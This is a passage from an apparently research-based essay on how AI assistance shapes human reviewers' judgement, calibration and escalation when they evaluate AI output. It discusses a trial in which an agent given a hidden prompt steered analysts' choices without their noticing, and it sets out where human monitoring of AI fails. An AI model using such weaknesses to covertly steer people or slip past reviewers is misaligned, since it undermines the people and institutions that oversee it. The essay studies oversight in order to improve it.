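About 54% of the analysts recommended expanding the service when the agent favoured this, and 36% when it did not. That gap may understate the agent's influence, because by then the analysts had an estimate, and whether it cleared the board's threshold largely settled the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That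 analysis covers at most 50 recommendations and needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent can steer a recommendation through earlier decisions, without saying anything about the recommendation itself.

The 23-point effect would be the most troubling if a larger trial confirmed it. It would mean that analysts whose own figures supported the service were recommending its closure because the agent preferred that. Fifty people, each making one recommendation, are too few to establish whether the effect is real.

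### What the analysts could report about the influence

After the task, the analysts explained each of their choices without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so at least 62% repeated its arguments without mentioning it. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

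Few participants mentioned the agent, but this is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it looks. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer honestly by giving their reasons without saying who supplied them. Calling a recommendation their own doesn't mean they denied the agent's influence either, since people also take ownership of conclusions that someone else persuaded them to accept.

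Krügel and colleagues asked their participants more directly whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said they would. But the judgements people believed they would have made alone also varied with the advice they had been randomly assigned, so many of them must have been wrong. They were more realistic about the other participants, and only 67% thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

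Expertise does not prevent this problem, which predates chatbots. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and cited the neighbourhood or their professional judgement.

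The analysts' confidence did not reveal the agent's influence either. In the Anthropic trial, analysts rated their confidence in their recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who followed the agent on all four analytical decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. An institution that reviewed only low-confidence recommendations would have missed most of the deference.

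All this counts against the easiest ways to monitor evaluators, such as asking how much they relied on AI. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that such questions capture only part of the AI's influence. Conversation logs provide more evidence. On 77% of the decisions in the trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdagdelen and colleagues think many analysts had not yet formed an opinion when the agent stated its preference. If so, they had no earlier view to remember giving up, which may be why they found the influence so hard to notice. Even a complete log, however, cannot show what an analyst would have chosen with a different agent or without one.

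### How far the result carries

The trial used one model and one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. An evaluator who has spent a decade in one field may start with firmer views. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, though a sample of 50 would reveal only large differences. The cooperative was also fictional, so nothing real depended on the answer, and with both options defensible, accepting the agent's suggestion was an easy way to avoid an argument.

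The researchers also made the agent more partisan than usual. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and it might have done so more often without the hidden prompt. But ordinary agents still have preferences. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, though we don't know how hard it would have argued for them.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early data could in principle have influenced the plan. That would matter for a borderline result, but it seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 72 points.

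Eleven other analysts worked without AI. A blind review found serious flaws in the method or code of six of their analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 analyses done with AI (6%). Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with AI. But these 11 had chosen to work without AI and may have differed from the others in skill or in how they usually worked, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors the AI prevented. It also doesn't affect the 86% figure, which is based on the coin tosses among people who all used AI.

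Still, an agent could well reduce errors and steer judgement at the same time. Cornelißen points out that reviewers who look only for mistakes will miss this influence, because the resulting choice isn't a mistake.

### Persuaded, or going along

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along with the agent. An analyst who changes her mind for a good reason is still exercising her judgement. For example, she might decide to weight farms by production because a colleague points out that a few large farms grow most of the crop. An analyst who simply goes along takes an option because the agent proposed it, and would have taken the opposite one just as readily if the agent had proposed that instead.

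There was a respectable case for each option, and a coin flip decided which one the agent presented. Had the coin landed the other way, an analyst persuaded by the agent might have found the argument for equal weights just as convincing. She can still reject a bad argument, which is what an institution needs if it wants reviewers to catch an agent's mistakes. But her agreement doesn't give the institution a second opinion, because her choice depends on the coin as much as the choice of someone who followed the agent without reading its argument.

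Removing the AI wouldn't leave a neutral judge, because nobody's preferences are independent in this sense. An analyst who works alone got her habits from a teacher or a favourite paper, and the immigration researchers' choices followed their politics. But people differ in their teachers and politics, whereas many teams may share one model's preferences.

The trial's data can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded by the agent from those who just went along with it. An analyst who repeats the agent's argument may have found it convincing, or may have borrowed it afterwards to justify a choice already made. 新智元 describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst agreed in a single line to use its recommendation. This looks like going along, though people also write short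 replies after reading carefully.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether moral advice has more influence when it comes with reasons. Its 1,269 participants received advice on the bridge dilemma, either with reasons or as a bare recommendation. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 70% of people who saw its reasons judged pushing right, compared with 77% of those who saw none. When it advised against pushing, 27% and 23% respectively judged it right. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with reasons and 3.49 without, so the reasons may have made the advice look better without making people more likely to follow it. The researchers suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful choice and rationalise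 it afterwards.

Analysts may behave differently. The participants in that experiment were members of the public who read a short chatbot answer from 2022 about a problem with no data to check, while the analysts worked with their agent for about an hour. A repeat of the Anthropic trial could settle whether analysts respond to an agent's reasons or just go along with its preference. Some agents would state a preference without reasons, and others would defend it with an argument that contains a flaw an expert should spot. Analysts who respond to reasons should follow these agents less often than analysts followed the agents in the original trial, while those who just go along should follow them about as often.

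Another test would be to give the analyst a later task without the agent. If she was persuaded that large farms deserve more weight, she should apply the same reasoning to a new cooperative and recognise a case in which it doesn't hold. Turner sets himself a similar standard. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. But an analyst could also get such an explanation from the agent, so her handling of a new case is better evidence than her explanation of the old one.

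## Calibration of a human reviewer

In the farming trial, the analysts' confidence did not reveal that they were deferring to the agent. A reviewer's confidence is useful only if it falls when she is more likely to be wrong. This depends on two properties, calibration and *discrimination*. If she is calibrated, she is right 80% of the time when she says 80%. Discrimination is how well her confidence separates her right judgements from her wrong ones. *Position* (2026), an argument for AI systems that monitor their own reasoning, warns that measures that don't separate such properties can confuse different sources of error. Measuring calibration or discrimination requires a ground truth, such as planted faults.

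### Three reviewers who are right equally often

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each check the same 100 chatbot answers, and each judges 80 correctly. Ana says she is 80% confident every time, and Ben says 95% every time. Carla is certain about 60 answers and gets them all right. She says 50% on the other 40 and gets 20 right.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

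Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one

Ben's 80 right judgements each cost him 0.05², and his 20 wrong ones each cost 0.95². The total is 18.25, or 0.1825 per answer.

The *expected calibration error* measures calibration alone. The researcher sorts judgements into bins by stated confidence, compares confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

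expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of judgements in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

A common measure of discrimination is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement was made with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence gives no information about which judgements are right, and 1 means it perfectly separates right judgements from wrong ones.

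| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% on all 100 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% on all 100 | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 100% on 60, 50% on 40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.875 |

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on every answer scores 0.16. Ben's overconfidence of 15 points adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to that score. Carla's discrimination subtracts 0.06, because she sorted the answers into a group with no errors and a group that is half wrong.

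A colleague with time to recheck 40 of Carla's answers could find all 20 of her errors by choosing the answers she was least sure of. Ana's and Ben's confidence doesn't help find their errors, and 40 answers picked at random from either reviewer would contain about eight. Yet Ana and Carla score equally well on expected calibration error. The measure is also unreliable in small samples. With ten judgements in each of four bins, even a perfectly calibrated reviewer would typically show an error of around 0.1 by chance.

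### Sensitivity and the threshold for raising an alarm

Many reviewers only pass or flag an item, without stating their confidence. Signal detection theory can still separate how well they spot faults from how readily they report them. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong.

The hit rate H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that she flags. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

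sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means she is better at telling faulty items from sound ones, and a higher c means she needs more evidence before she flags an item.

Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain rule-breaking. Working alone, a reviewer flags 16 of these and eight of the other 80. After months of working alongside an AI grader that clears almost everything, she flags 12 of the rule-breaking transcripts and three of the others. Her accuracy has risen slightly, from 88% to 89%, so an institution that tracked only accuracy would think she had improved. Her sensitivity is almost the same (2.1 before, 2.0 after), but her criterion for flagging has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, and she now misses eight cases of rule-breaking instead of four.

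Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind in the opposite direction. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But in all three groups that received the AI's recommendation, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than for people working alone, meaning they accepted a theme on less evidence. A fifth group could use the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

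Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. This conclusion is too strong. The participants were members of the public, and even if knowledge doesn't predict the criterion overall, a recommendation could still shift knowledgeable people less or more than others. Each phase of the experiment also had only ten trials, so the estimates of each person's hit and false-alarm rates are rough.

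Short tests cause another problem, because they are more likely to produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to each count, so a reviewer who finds all four planted errors gets a hit rate of 4.5/5 instead of 1. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to design a commercial test of how well people work with AI. They point out that a test that scores only hits rewards people for suspecting everything, so they place true but surprising statements beside the errors. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm misses and false alarms do.

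### Confidence in the item, in the AI and in oneself

When an AI grader clears a transcript, the reviewer has to estimate how likely the transcript is to be clean, how often the grader is right about similar transcripts, and how often she would notice a problem herself. She can be well calibrated on one of these and badly wrong on another. For instance, she may know that the grader is right 95% of the time overall, but not that it is right only 60% of the time on transcripts involving money.

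Researchers can score the first estimate with the measures above. For the second estimate, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and bias is a tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. In its model, a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are similarly accurate, but a person with a more accurate AI should lean towards accepting. The right level of trust therefore differs between reviewers and can change for the same reviewer as the AI improves. The AI's own discrimination matters too. In the theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

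People often seem to get the third estimate wrong. *Knowing What You Handed Over* (Cowell, 2026) cites research on classification tasks in which people working with an AI beat the AI alone only when the AI decided who took each case. When people decided, the gain disappeared because they misjudged their own ability and delegated the wrong cases.

### How AI help changes people's confidence

An AI can disturb these estimates even when its own confidence is accurate. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to use details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI, then another 40 alone, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and its average confidence was 80.4%, while people working without it were right about 64% of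 the time.

Participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and afterwards stayed closer to it than at the start. Their accuracy did not change. During the stage with AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident. Confidence of 80% matched the accuracy of the AI's answers but not of theirs. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no significant correlation in the later stages.

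Participants stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer to each question, so the influence must have come from earlier questions. Requiring reviewers to commit to a view before seeing the AI's may therefore protect the view without protecting their confidence in it. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and in the final stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Evaluators of AI systems rarely get such feedback.

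When the AI acted as an adviser, the worse-calibrated participants deferred to it less, presumably because they were too sure of themselves. They rejected more of its correct answers and adopted fewer of its wrong ones.

The experiment had no group that worked through all three stages without AI, and the AI's average confidence was the same for everyone. Some participants who began above the AI's level came down, which counts against a general boost in confidence, but people with unusually high or low averages tend to move towards the middle anyway. A better test would randomly assign people to AIs with different levels of confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgements of their own competence, calls this transfer of confidence a robust mechanism, citing Li and colleagues' experiment and a study of overreliance, but there is too little direct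 evidence for that claim.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. In the first experiment, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's suggestions, from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. Plans by people who took the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined it. But only 15% of the plans by people who took the advice included the missing step, compared with 30% for those who declined. Among those who took the advice, people with more confidence in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues infer that the advice disrupted calibration, and that people who declined it had some insight into their own performance.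 However, the positive link between confidence and completeness among those who declined was not statistically significant.

In the first experiment, people chose whether to take the advice, so a second experiment with 300 participants assigned it at random. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The result for self-confidence is less firm, because the two groups did not differ overall and the advice only weakened the link between people's confidence before and after the task.

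*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also provides evidence against a general loss of calibration. It compared 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. Everyone predicted their score on a six-question final test. On average, all five groups underestimated themselves by between half a question and one question, with no significant difference between them. Discrimination did not differ significantly either, with an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with ordinary AI help. However, six questions per person are too few to measure discrimination well, and the researchers had to exclude everyone who got all of them right or all of them wrong. Overall, AI can change people's confidence, but whether this makes them worse calibrated probably depends on how confident they were to begin with, how the AI expresses its own confidence, and whether they learn the right answers.

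### Half a million bookkeeping reviews

An institution may hope to infer reviewers' confidence from how they work instead of asking them about it. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) reports an attempt to do this with 541,621 review events by 483 reviewers on an accounting platform. An AI categorised each transaction, and a bookkeeper confirmed its answer (71% of the time) or corrected it. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it.

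They treated each pairing of a reviewer and a client business as a separate case and gave it an expertise score based only on behaviour. Review time made up 40% of the score, and the rest came from how rarely the reviewer revised her own decisions and how consistent she was in her pattern of confirming and correcting. They then split the cases with few revisions by whether at least 85% of corrections survived.

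| Group | Cases | Behavioural score | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

Sinha and Pandey sorted the groups by survival, so a gap in survival was inevitable, although its size is striking. Their main finding is that the behavioural score ranked the groups the wrong way round. A reviewer may be quick and decisive because she knows the client's books or because she isn't thinking, and the record of her behaviour looks much the same in either case.

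The label "overconfident" is a guess, because nobody asked these reviewers how confident they were. Sinha and Pandey say this group was faster because it was not deliberating at all. But they give full marks for time to reviews of 30 seconds to five minutes and only half marks to reviews of under ten seconds, so snap decisions would have lowered the group's score.

A more serious weakness is that survival measures agreement rather than correctness. A correction survives if nobody looks at it again, which may happen often because a bookkeeper on this platform typically serves the same clients for months. A valid correction fails if a second reviewer trusts the AI too much and restores its original answer, so the measure could penalise the independent reviewers that an institution most needs. It also ignores the 71% of events in which the reviewer confirmed the AI's answer, so someone who approved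 nearly all of the AI's errors and made a few safe corrections would have a perfect record.

Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that a pool of overconfident reviewers could let wrong corrections survive, and that an external ground truth would be better. They argue that noise in the pool can't explain a gap as wide as 99.2% versus 5.2%. That is probably true of random noise, but a consistent disagreement between reviewers could explain it. For example, if one bookkeeper files a client's software subscriptions under office costs and a colleague always moves them to IT, nearly all of the first bookkeeper's corrections would fail, even if both categories were acceptable.

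They also found that between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived, however long a reviewer had worked with a client, and concluded that calibration is a stable trait which people do not learn on the job. These rates are hard to reconcile with a large group whose corrections almost never survived, unless that group made very few corrections. Overall survival was 98.4%. If 5.2% is the survival rate for all the group's corrections pooled, the group made less than 2% of all corrections, despite accounting for 16% of the 3,579 cases studied. That would be fewer than five corrections per case on average, which is too few to tell whether a reviewer was overconfident or just unlucky.

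Such a small share of corrections would barely change the survival rate at any stage, whether or not these reviewers improved. Survival rose only from 98.6% in the first week to 99.2% in weeks four to eight, but that is a sizeable drop in the share of corrections overturned, from 1.4% to 0.8%. Sinha and Pandey measured experience as time with a particular client, so a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience counts as new whenever she takes on a new client. The table therefore can't show whether reviewers learn.

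Sinha and Pandey had more success predicting when reviewers would correct the AI. An estimate based on details such as the vendor and past confirmation rates had an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the AI's own confidence. Among the 20% of transactions with the lowest predicted chance of confirmation, reviewers had corrected 92.5%. The estimate could direct attention to doubtful items, but it too is based on reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers habitually missed some type of error, it would rate those items as safe.

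### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Giving reviewers more time doesn't necessarily improve their calibration. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* for scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw the answer of a model they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

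After this research, participants became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer. Participants' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% for those who also received the model's suggestions on what to research. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by copying it.

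A search that finds no error is usually only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and research exposes five of the 25 wrong answers and never contradicts a right one. Of the 95 answers that remain, 75 are right, so a well-calibrated researcher's confidence in each should rise from 75% to 79%. Confidence in the five exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of finding an error or misread what they found. The result may not apply to specialists, who would know better where to look.

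Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered alone when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The evidence is indirect, since people may also have sent more messages about harder questions.

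A reviewer who answers when she is sure and copies the AI otherwise can score well without checking anything. Suppose she knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 30 of those 40 right and 45 of the other 60. The AI scores 75 alone, and she scores 85. A better AI might get 39 of the 40 and 57 of the 60. She then scores 97, only one more than the AI, and catches none of its three errors on the questions she can't answer. Her score also depends on knowing which answers she knows. If she is sure of 40 answers but right on only 34, she scores 79 with the first AI, still four more than if she had copied it throughout, but 91 with the second, five fewer than if she had copied it.

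Showing people an AI's arguments for both answers to a question may help when the AI is wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, participants who could question a model freely were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. In the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

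### Judging the same thing twice

All these measures assume that a reviewer's standards stay the same long enough to be assessed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, among a set of AI-generated ideas. The two ratings were a median of 23 days apart and agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings.

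The study gives only weak evidence that standards moved in one direction, although the word "drift" in its title suggests they did. Ratings rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The relative weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly either. The study mostly shows that the same person can rate the same idea quite differently a few weeks later.

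This inconsistency makes it harder to detect an AI's influence on one evaluator. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating of a single idea has to change by about 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary variation. If an evaluator gives a session 6 out of 10 in March and 3 in April, after she starts using an AI grader, the drop may just be ordinary variation. Averaging over many repeated items reduces this variation. If evaluators of AI systems are as inconsistent as these researchers, and their variations are independent from item to item, an institution would need about 20 repeated items to detect a one-point shift in one person's standards. It would also need to collect the first set of ratings before that person starts using the AI.

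## Escalating doubt instead of deciding alone

A reviewer who knows when she is likely to be wrong still has to act on it, and she can do so by escalating the case, which means passing it on with her doubt stated. Suppose an AI grader has cleared a transcript in which the tested model deleted a log file, and she can't tell whether the model was tidying up or hiding something. If she writes "can't tell" and moves on, she has abstained rather than escalated, and the question may end there. If she changes the grade to "rule-breaking", she has overridden the grader and settled the question alone. If her colleagues all think the transcript is clean and she records a different view, she is dissenting, which doesn't require doubt. Escalating also differs from reporting misconduct because it doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

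The evaluator has to notice the deletion, judge it serious enough to raise, and pass her doubt on. Her doubt then has to be included in the final report, unless someone resolves it first. She may think the deletion trivial, or keep quiet because the deadline is near, and a manager may cut her note from the summary. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of the problems that should appear in the report will get there.

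### When a doubt is worth passing on

A simple rule is to escalate when the chance of an error, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of escalating:

escalate if p × C > c, or equivalently if p > c / C

Here p is the probability that the reviewer would be wrong if she decided alone, C is the loss from a wrong verdict, and c is the loss from escalating, such as a specialist's time. If C is 100 and c is 5, the threshold for p is 5%. A reviewer who is 93% sure should escalate, and one who is 97% sure should decide for herself.

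With a threshold this low, most escalations will turn out to be unnecessary. At 5% doubt, the reviewer would have been right in 19 out of 20 cases. An institution that treats those 19 escalations as mistakes will teach its reviewers to wait for more doubt than the rule requires. The rule also depends on calibration, since a reviewer who puts her doubt at 3% when it should be 10% will keep cases she should escalate.

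The calculation assumes that the specialist always gets the case right. If the specialist corrects only half of the wrong verdicts, the threshold doubles to 10%. If the specialist also overturns 2% of the right ones, the threshold rises to about 13%. The reviewer may also see the costs differently from the institution. If she expects to bear the full cost of asking but only a tenth of the cost of an error, her personal threshold is 5/10, or 50%.

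### What an escalation rate leaves out

The share of cases a reviewer escalates is easy to count but means little unless we know how difficult the cases were. In an invented example, two reviewers each escalate 10 of their 100 cases.

| Reviewer | Faulty cases | Faulty cases escalated | Sound cases escalated | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5 | 4 | 6 | 80% | 6% |
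| Emil | 40 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 3% |

Dora and Emil both have an escalation rate of 10%, but Dora escalates most of the faulty cases she reviews, while Emil misses most of his. This difference shows up in their hit and false-alarm rates, calculated here from escalated cases instead of flagged ones.

Even the hit rate can be unfair to a skilled reviewer, because she can reject an item herself when she is rightly sure it is faulty. A better base for the rate is the set of cases she would have got wrong alone, but identifying them requires her provisional verdict on every case, including those she escalates. Either version needs a ground truth, which usually means planting faults.

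### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tracked in detail how reviewers checked an AI coding agent's work. The 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the required tests did not catch. Participants knew these tests covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

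The researchers traced 71 tasks with silent defects through the stages of checking.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check, for a total of 28 of 71. Most failures came before anyone had evidence of a problem. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

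These participants had nobody to escalate to, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have reported their doubts. It does suggest that many had none. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a rule to escalate when unsure would have caught few of these failures.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people used the scale differently. Instead of asking reviewers how sure they are, an institution might therefore learn more by asking which cases they checked less carefully than usual.

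Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. The share of tasks on which they made some extra check stayed at about 92%, so measuring only how often they checked would have missed the improvement. They had seen their results between the two halves, and their later checks appear to have been better targeted, though practice could also explain part of the gain.

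Professional developers can be just as ready to trust a passing test. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at a single technology company. These users rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some judged an agent's work by the quality of its plan. This may be sensible for a quick prototype, but an evaluator who relies on an AI grader's summary in the same way will have little reason to doubt the cases it covers.

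### Experts who noticed errors but rarely changed their scores

The participants in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) were closer to professional evaluators. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They scored each video alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores to be wrong by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some errors were planted.

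Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They caught more errors when the AI was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%).

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers escalate with the same hit and false-alarm rates as these experts. They would escalate 22 wrong scores and 95 right ones, which costs 585 under the cost rule, and miss 28 errors, which costs 2,800. The total is 3,385 if specialists resolve every escalated case correctly. Escalating everything and escalating nothing would each cost 5,000, so these reviewers lower the total even though they miss more than half of the errors.

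The experts revised their own scores in 21% of judgements on planted errors, only slightly more than the 17% on correct outputs. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But these experts had already scored the videos alone, so those who spotted a planted error often had good reason to keep their score. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the reference answer.

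Because the experts rarely revised their scores, an institution that kept only the final scores would have had little record of the errors they had noticed. The agreement ratings preserved that information, and Dong and colleagues suggest using disagreement to decide which items need another look. Reviewers would then need a place to record "I think the AI is wrong here" even when their own score stays the same.

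The exact rates may not carry over to other work. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that experts could verify from the video, and errors in an AI evaluation can be much harder to check. The reference answers came from one researcher, who had seen the AI's comments. But agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct outputs about equally well when the researchers instead used averages of the experts' unaided scores.

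### Whether AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know"

AI advice can also remove doubts that people would otherwise have expressed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 members of the public. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

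In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. They declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. With money at stake, people consulted the AI less, but those with access to it still declined far less often than those without.

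Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know how unreliable it was. With equal gains and losses, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people who could use AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Given that confidence, answering was reasonable. Their mistake was being too confident, which was expensive. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

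The result may not apply to specialists working in their own field, and nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. Participants could decline to answer, but they could not escalate the question to get an answer from someone else.

The evidence on experts is thin and comes mostly from pathology. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, pathologists using AI asked for about 40% fewer second opinions and about 20% fewer extra tissue stains. Only the second opinions count as escalation, because a stain gathers more evidence before the pathologist decides. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* gives reasons to doubt that the fall in stain requests would carry over to routine work. The four pathologists knew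 that colleagues had already ordered stains for every slide, and in the phase without AI they could look at those stains at no cost. At least two weeks later, they judged the same slides with AI.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, a prospective study of 1,613 cases at three English hospitals, makes the fall in stain requests more credible. The odds that pathologists requested extra stains for a case were between 50% and 67% lower with AI, depending on the hospital. The paper describes this as a gain in efficiency, and it may well be, but fewer requests could mean either that the AI resolved doubts correctly or that it only made pathologists feel surer. To find out which, researchers would have to order the omitted stains and second opinions anyway and see how many changed the diagnosis. There appears to be no comparable study of people who evaluate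 AI systems, so how AI affects their readiness to escalate remains unknown.

### Cases that never reach a person

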